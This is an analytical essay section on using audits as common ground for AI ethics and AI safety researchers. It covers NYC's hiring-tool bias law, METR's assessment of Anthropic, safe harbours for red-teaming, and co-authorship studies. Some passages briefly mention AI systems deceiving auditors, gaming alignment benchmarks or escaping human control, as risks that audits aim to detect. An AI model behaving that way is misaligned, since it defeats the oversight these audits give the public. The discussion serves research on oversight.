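An ethics researcher and a safety researcher can both want an outsider to inspect an AI company while disagreeing about what the inspection should look for. Shared accountability, the remaining proposal for uniting the two communities, builds on this. The proposals based on agency, layered evaluation and power all depend on some claim about where harm comes from. Supporters of shared accountability ask only for agreement on a practice, usually an audit, in which someone with a defined degree of independence and access assesses a system or its developer against stated criteria. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support audits because employers use biased software, while someone who expects it within five years can support them because a company racing its competitors is a poor judge of its own models.

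### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges make such agreements when they reach the same verdict by different theories. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in its preparatory work, reported that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

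Stix and Maas set two conditions. First, the underlying disagreement must be fairly intractable, either because nobody expects to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to reason it through. Second, there must be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to address. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety only partly meets the first condition, because evidence could narrow the disagreement about where AI is heading, though probably not the difference in values. Stix and Maas also admit that they assume urgency and that others may contest it.

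Stix and Maas's best example concerns opaque systems that steer what people see and do. A researcher worried about present harms may want to restrict these systems because companies use them to profit from surveillance, while one worried about the distant future may fear that a generation will use them to make its own values permanent. Both can support the same rules on transparency and privacy. Stix and Maas suggest similar cooperation on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that criminals could misuse.

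They also argue that policymakers listen to united experts and treat divided ones as interest groups. They cite three episodes. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA. A group of technical and social scientists with concrete common goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence because of it. Three chosen cases can't show how often unity gives experts influence, and it isn't clear that any of these groups had to overcome a disagreement as deep as the one between people who fear extinction and people who call that fear a distraction.

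Such an agreement can fail in several ways. Suppose both communities campaign for a law that requires developers of large models to admit outside auditors. The agreement may not last, because nobody worked out its limits. If a small model starts rejecting job applicants unfairly, ethics researchers will want to extend the law to cover it, and safety researchers may not see the point. Settling on audits might also keep the two groups from discussing outright bans on some uses, which both might have come to prefer.

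Stix and Maas consider vagueness the worst outcome. They contrast the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names safety tests a developer can pass or fail. Everyone can sign the principle, but it obliges nobody to do anything, and the signatories lose the chance to argue openly about what they meant. Whether audits can unite the two communities therefore depends on their details.

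### The six parts of an audit

Two examples illustrate those details. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. The other example is a 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

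| Part | Bias audit of a hiring tool | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what the auditor examines | One tool's results for different groups of applicants | A company's research, including its models, staff and computing power |
| Criteria: what the auditor compares it with | Ratios that city rules define, with no pass mark | The company's earlier rate of progress, with no fixed formula |
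| Access: what the auditor can see | Records of who applied and whom the tool favoured | Internal data and interviews, but not everything |
| Independence: the auditor's ties to the audited party | No role in making or using the tool and no financial interest in it | No payment from the company, but free use of its models |
| Publication: what outsiders learn | A summary on the employer's website | A public report, which the company may redact |
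| Consequence: what follows | Fines for skipping the audit, but none for a bad result | Nothing compulsory |

The two assessments differ most in their criteria. Suppose a hiring tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes 0.75 has complied. Competent auditors with the same records will get the same ratio. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool selects good applicants, so a useless tool that chose at random would score close to 1. The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability.

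METR first had to decide how to measure progress. Its main estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so two competent assessors could easily disagree. The hiring auditor also studies decisions an employer has already made, whereas METR's readers mostly want to know what will happen next.

The remaining parts have more in common. Auditors of hiring tools and of frontier developers both need evidence that the public can't get. The audited parties have reasons to prefer a friendly auditor and a discreet report, and a bad result matters only if somebody acts on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about inadequate governance mechanisms, and they list jointly designed evaluation regimes as one way the fields could be bridged.

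### Two lineages and three joint proposals

Each community came to audits separately. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed that companies audit their own systems from initial design to the release decision, collecting documents at every stage so that auditors could object before anyone was harmed. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who later criticized the 2023 open letter, were co-authors. An internal auditor sees far more than an outsider but works for the company being audited.

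*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many colleagues, addressed a different problem. AI companies were making promises that outsiders could not check. The paper's recommendations already covered both communities' concerns, and included third-party audits, better records of how developers build systems, ways to share incident reports, and rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws.

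Researchers who test models without an invitation face a more basic obstacle, which is that the testing itself may break the company's terms of use. To find out whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse or instructions for a weapon, they have to ask it for them, and the company can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to promise a legal safe harbour, under which they won't sue people for good-faith research, and a technical one, under which they won't suspend those people's accounts. Signatories of the accompanying open letter included Deborah Raji, the first author of the 2020 paper on internal audits, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the journalist Julia Angwin.

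*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* treats the technical promise as necessary for getting more out of earlier or deeper access. Companies already invited some researchers to test models before release, but they chose whom to invite. A safe harbour would reduce that control. Unusually, both communities can support it without bargaining, because the same promise protects researchers whether they test models for slurs or for information about pathogens.

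Finding a flaw is of little use if nobody receives the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by many of the same researchers, makes three proposals that borrow from software security. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for the people who look for them. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect those who report them. The third is a way to send reports to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

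Both proposals rely on what an outsider can learn by using a product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would instead give auditors secure access to a company's staff, governance documents, computing records, training processes and the insides of its models. The auditors would check the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The paper argues that publishing more information will never be enough, because some of it is legitimately confidential and most of it takes expertise to interpret. A developer may also use its most dangerous model only internally, where no customer could test it.

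Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The proposal also calls for findings to expire when the assumptions behind them fail, since a change to a model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

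The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. These risks go beyond catastrophes, and a biased model could reasonably count as unintended behaviour. But the proposal applies only to companies that build frontier systems or significantly extend them, and mainly to those that keep their weights private, so it excludes an employer that merely uses a hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues answer that one audit of a widely used model helps everyone who builds on it, and that high-risk settings will need further assessments. That is a good reason to start with the developers of such models, but auditing them would not cover the welfare office, whose formula isn't built on a frontier model.

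### The hiring-tool law in practice

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

The missing reports don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that concludes that its managers still make the real decisions can post nothing, and outsiders can't tell from its website whether it is breaking the law.

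A later review, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, suggests that the agency enforcing the law, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's audit called enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. In a newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office explained that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

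This left the department relying on complaints from applicants who often didn't know that software had screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling will help only a little unless the city can also find out which employers use the tools, for example by asking vendors for their customer lists.

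### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and said Anthropic would start immediately. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would study the material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

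METR began work in August. The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal benchmark results, staffing, computing power and surveys. But it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

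They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of AI, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Both figures were uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that the main estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

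Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether important findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

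If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could put people at risk, so the redactions have a serious purpose. But they also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence had to be removed. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside can check. Readers have to take the judgement in the public report on Anthropic largely on trust, whereas an audit posted in New York at least contains the figures.

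Evidence can stay confidential even if more than one outsider sees it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A rival evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same restrictions. If it independently reached a similar conclusion, readers would have more reason to accept the judgement.

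The terms of METR's reviews have also varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, apart from a few points marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot therefore had the deepest access, but its readers saw the least of the key evidence. This may be because a company that shows its auditor more secrets has more to redact.

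### What the rules require

The law treats the two kinds of audit inconsistently. New York City requires an outside audit of hiring tools. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies hiring software as high-risk but generally lets the developer assess it. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

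For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale accidents and loss of control, but it doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks for independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how far they involved outside evaluators, but they can comply without involving any.

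The Digital Services Act, another European law, comes closer to a shared audit. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check, among other things, how the company handles risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. These risks include harms to both individuals and society, and nobody had to agree on which mattered more before the audits began. However, the law doesn't cover a company that trains a dangerous model without running one of these services.

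Other commitments are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 and says they fulfil the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a stronger promise in September, to embed evaluators with employee-level access. A pledge to "partner" with evaluators doesn't specify how much access they get, so a company can keep it while giving much less than people expected. Stix and Maas were worried about this vagueness.

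### Do audits make companies look better than they are?

Some critics think audits mainly help the companies. A firm can display a report as a seal of approval and carry on as before, and the experts who wrote it become part of its publicity. The worry is greatest for people who object to a practice altogether. If they believe software shouldn't choose whom to employ, they will think that auditors who help raise women's impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 have still accepted the practice.

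METR's record is some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) announced that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An organisation that existed to flatter Anthropic would not have published either finding, though neither obliged the company to do anything.

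Uninvited audits are a better reply. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems for classifying faces by sex, without the companies' permission. The systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had reduced those errors. Two companies that the first audit had not named still performed much worse on darker-skinned women. The named companies faced no penalty except publicity, which seems to have worked. Stix and Maas list the effect of publicly naming faulty products among the questions both communities should want to study.

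The companies gained no seal of approval from an audit they hadn't asked for. But uninvited audits work best when anyone can observe the harm by using the product. An outside researcher couldn't have learned from Anthropic's website how much the company's models speed up its own research. Critics of audits by invitation therefore have good reason to support safe harbours for outside researchers, but people worried about hidden capabilities still need someone with access inside the company.

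### The quarrel over criteria

Even if the two communities agree to hold audits, their old dispute can start again when someone has to write the standard that the auditor applies. They may disagree, for example, about whether an assessment of a new model should spend a week on stereotypes and a day on biological weapons, or the reverse. They would hardly have needed an incompletely theorised agreement if they had already agreed on how important each harm is.

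Even a single harm can lack an agreed measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much talk of auditing is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. An auditor can't verify a claim that nobody has stated precisely. Cotra considers auditing a valuable role to aim for, but she wants companies to publish evidence so that many people can work out what the standards should be. The redactions in METR's report make her concern more pressing, because standards can't improve much if only one evaluator sees the best evidence.

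Fairness has better measurements, but people don't agree on which to use. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group. Another test might measure how often the tool rejects people who would have done the job well. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, and choosing between the tests involves a judgement about what employers owe applicants.

An audit also can't correct unjust criteria. The welfare office's formula could get a perfect score if the standard required only that the office apply the official weights accurately and treat all applicants alike. Auditors would catch the missing right of appeal only if the criteria required one, and adding that requirement is a political decision.

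The sensible response is for the two communities to share only the rules on access, independence, publication and consequences. They could campaign for those rules together, while each field writes criteria for the harms it understands. Someone auditing a hiring system wouldn't need a view on superintelligence. The agreement would still have substance, because each shared rule is specific enough for a company to break. But it wouldn't settle which audits a regulator should pay for when it can't afford all of them, and each field could still ignore the other's results.

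### Auditors who depend on the company

The other persistent objection is that auditors depend on the organisations they examine. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to the company, and any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

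By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, which its wider research also draws on. Free use of a model is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but access may be a larger one, because an evaluator whose work and reputation depend on seeing inside frontier companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whoever pays its salaries. METR has still written critical reviews, so the pressure hasn't silenced it, but we can't tell from them what a less dependent organisation would have written.

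Brundage and colleagues propose some straightforward remedies: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The standard terms matter even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have an even chance of passing a borderline company, and their judgements are independent. If the company quietly hires all three and publishes only the best result, it has a seven in eight chance (1 − 0.5³) of having a pass to publish.

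They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. That would make auditors accountable to someone besides their clients, but it wouldn't by itself make any company give them access.

An auditor needs powers that the company can't take back. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome report. Legal authority also isn't enough without information. New York City's enforcement department could fine employers but didn't know which of them used automated hiring tools. METR, by contrast, learned a great deal about Anthropic but couldn't compel it to do anything. A legislature could combine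 authority with access by giving an official inspector the right to enter, see the evidence and order changes. Some people in both AI ethics and AI safety would resist this because they distrust governments more than companies.

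## Which framings each community has accepted

Agency, layered evaluation, concentrated power and shared audits have all found supporters, but support can mean anything from a footnote to a law. Acceptance comes in four rising degrees:

- Mention: a researcher cites the framing or borrows its vocabulary.
- Use: a researcher relies on it in their own work, for example to decide what to measure.
- Joint commitment: people from both communities write or sign something that rests on it.
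- Adoption: an institution builds it into its rules, budget or routine work.

Each degree of acceptance usually takes more effort than the one before. A citation takes one line, whereas an institution that adopts a framing has to commit staff time to it. People can skip a degree, for example by signing a statement about concentrated power without having studied the subject. One community may use a framing that the other ignores, so each community needs a separate assessment.

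Two studies of published papers measure how much the communities interact overall. Neither covers particular framings, but both help us judge how strongly a citation or a co-authored paper suggests that a community has accepted one.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were about other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

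A paper counts as pure safety if all its keywords come from the safety list, pure ethics if they all come from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. By this test there were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. An author's label is based on all of that author's papers together. Some keywords are very general. "Validation" is on the safety list, for instance, so a fairness paper that mentions validating a result may count as mixed.

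Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily in co-authorship, which here means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, whether safety or ethics. They put it at 83.1%. If the two fields were equally large and authors chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that over 80% of links join two people from the same field is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed, and so belonged to neither field. They don't explain how they counted links to mixed authors, but their other figures strongly suggest that they counted only two groups. They report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. If there were 100 links between the fields, those percentages would imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 same-field links out of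 591, or 83.1%, so two groups are enough to produce the figure of over 80%.

So the calculation must have either left out mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. It can't have left them out if it used the published labels, because homophily would then have to be 100%. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. Most likely, the calculation counted each mixed author towards the field they leaned to.

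If so, the two figures are compatible, because many researchers use some of the other field's vocabulary but mostly write with people who lean the same way. The 83.1% is also somewhat inflated, because any two co-authors share at least one paper, which pulls both their labels in the same direction. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling doesn't correct for this inflation.

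They also stress that links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors. But with shuffled field labels, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever field they work in.

The distances between authors are also less dramatic. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 23.6% of author pairs within safety, 16.9% of pairs that cross between the fields, and only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. A randomly chosen ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. Because the ethics community is loosely connected, one prominent ethicist's support for a framing is a weak reason to conclude that the field accepts it.

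### Papers that discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. In the latest version of their study, the language model GPT-6 Luna scored all but 19 of their 3,555 papers, which had no full text online. It rated each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the combinations of high and low scores gave four modes.

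| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,690 | about 1,680 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers, and only 59 papers fell under bridging. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were twice as likely as ethics papers to fall under coexistence, which means they mentioned ethical concerns alongside technical ones without discussing what ethics researchers think about those concerns.

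Citations follow a similar pattern. About 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other field. Another 34% of safety papers and 21% of ethics papers refer to it but count as disengaged. Safety papers are thus more likely to mention ethics than ethics papers are to mention safety, but most papers that mention the other field don't engage with it. Confrontation may be more useful than a polite citation, since a critic has to address the other side's argument.

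When researchers engage with the other field, they often write about values. Roughly three in ten bridging papers are about moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to an ethical question about whose preferences should count. In confronting papers, researchers dispute whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target. None of the main unifying framings starts from this question, although it seems to be where the two fields meet most directly.

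The results for public oversight are more relevant to audits. Oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. Ethics papers discuss it more often when they confront safety, in seven of 26.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh credit ethics researchers with many auditing methods, including tests for bias and standard documents that describe datasets and models, so this result doesn't mean that ethics researchers reject audits. Most of the papers that developed these methods had no reason to discuss AI safety. The groups are also small. If three more of the ethics papers had been on oversight, the share would have risen from 5% to 19%.

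The 95.4% figure needs similar caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but the scoring can't distinguish refusal from silence. Someone who proves a theorem about reinforcement learning may have nothing against fairness research and no reason to mention it. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields might score as disengaged, and without scores for other pairs of fields, we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

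The model's scores are also open to question. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the rarer modes and a random 100 that it had called disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for no more agreement than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found those reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The model's reasons may well have pointed to things they had missed, but the higher figures no longer measure independent agreement.

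A sample of 100 disengaged papers is also too small to rule out many missed cases. If the model had missed engagement in 2% of the 3,364 papers it first classified as disengaged, that would be 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers in the study. The broad contrast between confrontation from ethics and coexistence from safety is probably more reliable than the exact counts.

### How researchers have answered each proposal

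Mitchell's team and Staufer's team both used the idea of agency from the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, although Mitchell's team preferred the word "autonomy". Mitchell's use of the idea is more significant because she had criticised the 2023 open letter.

Layered evaluation has drawn less reaction, although the ethics conference AIES published a version of it. On the safety side, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the large number of coexistence papers may reflect calls for a sociotechnical approach, including the one by Weidinger and colleagues. But they add that these papers don't integrate AI ethics concerns in any depth. If they are right, many safety researchers have accepted the sociotechnical vocabulary but little of the research that goes with it. Their explanation is an interpretation, though, and they didn't study sociotechnical safety separately because they found it unclear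 what the term means in practice.

Both communities use the idea of concentrated power, but AI Now starts from monopoly and surveillance, while 80,000 Hours starts from coups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh most clearly endorse the related argument that small harms accumulate, and they recommend building a shared framework on it. This isn't independent support, however, because Kasirzadeh wrote the original paper.

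Both fields already carry out audits, but they developed their auditing practices separately, so the popularity of audits is weak evidence that either community accepts them as a way to unite with the other.

### What people signed in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 Kate Crawford called warnings about superhuman machines a distraction. In September 2025 she signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". Other signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project.

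The text gave each of them something to support. It lists engineered pandemics beside disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign doesn't endorse any specific line, but its examples include keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning social scoring and mass surveillance. Someone who cares only about surveillance could sign without changing their mind about superintelligence, so we can't infer from Crawford's signature that she has abandoned her earlier view. But she did sign a text that presents both kinds of danger as urgent, which the critics of the 2023 letter had refused to do.

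The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published the following month, is more definite and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The introduction mentions lost civil liberties and disempowerment along with extinction, but the demand comes from AI safety. The institute publicised the support of scientists such as Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell. The page now shows 71,390 signatures, which are evidence of public support but don't show how many AI ethics researchers agree.

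*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the clearest joint commitment on power. Its preamble warns against "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines", and preventing this is one of its five themes. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, signed it. Bengio and Russell also signed, as did Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction. Trade unions and the consumer group Public Citizen endorsed it as organisations.

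*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition wrote the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, which is a stronger form of agreement than signing a finished letter. Hardin works for the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2023 letter. Whittaker's support suggests that the institute can now attract at least some critics of the technology industry.

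The declaration also combines a concern about agency with a demand for outside oversight. It calls for independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, unless it is obvious that people could control them, and for these reviewers to have the authority to forbid a system. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

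None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, the treatment of data workers or environmental damage, though some cover children, family bonds, religious practice and privacy. This choice of topics may reflect the breadth of the coalition, whose signatories range from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. People from both research communities agreed on a text about power, but it leaves out much of what AI ethics researchers study.

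Alondra Nelson and Bengio together sponsored an earlier declaration that does mention fairness, and officials from the Center for AI Safety, IBM and Alibaba signed it. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* quotes the declaration's commitment to "human rights, privacy, fairness, and dignity for all". Few people would refuse to sign such general language, so signatures on it are weaker evidence of agreement than signatures on a demand to prosecute executives.

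By November 2026 a leading safety organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was giving priority to concerns about power. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that it had joined a coalition in signing the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that AI which improves itself could "concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the centre led the statement and that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. These prizes don't show whether a signatory belongs to AI ethics, so this is mainly evidence that the power framing has spread within AI safety.

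Not everyone in AI safety welcomes the change. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, describes a dispute over whether to campaign on jobs, surveillance and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will eventually drop extinction risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group that endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, thinks those concerns share a cause, which is that unaccountable executives and investors are gathering enormous power. That is close to the common-cause argument. But McCoy is an organiser trying to build a coalition, and safety researchers may be harder to persuade.

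### A conference for both fields

Working together takes longer than signing a statement and usually needs a place to meet and publish. The 2023 Stanford workshop lasted two days. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI offers a more permanent venue, a conference with published proceedings. The second volume, from July 2026, includes Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship.

They welcome the conference but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Researchers could attend for years and hear talks only from their own field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give parallel tracks that never meaningfully intersect as an example of compartmentalised coexistence. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Writing together would be a better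 test of acceptance than attendance, because co-authors would have to agree on a question and a method.

The association's leadership has strong links to AI safety. Its interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell directs, and helped organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Ethics researchers may reasonably wait to see who chooses the papers and speakers before they treat the conference as their own. The association hasn't chosen between the framings. Its name combines "safe" and "ethical", and people can publish there without accepting any account of what the two fields have in common.

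Neither bibliometric study covered this conference, so both missed a place where joint work is especially likely to appear. However, one young conference could hardly have changed totals based on thousands of papers.

### How government institutes changed their remits

According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since created similar bodies. These institutes were an opportunity to put a broad definition of safety, such as Kamala Harris's, into practice.

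In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments were moving away from the term "AI safety", under which some researchers had hoped to include discrimination.

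Britain's AI Security Institute still covers more than dangerous capabilities. It says it wants to understand the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI, and it has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Those experiments count as research on human interaction in the layered scheme. But the institute didn't have to adopt the scheme to choose this subject, and the institute's exclusion of bias removes one of the main reasons for ethics researchers to support it.

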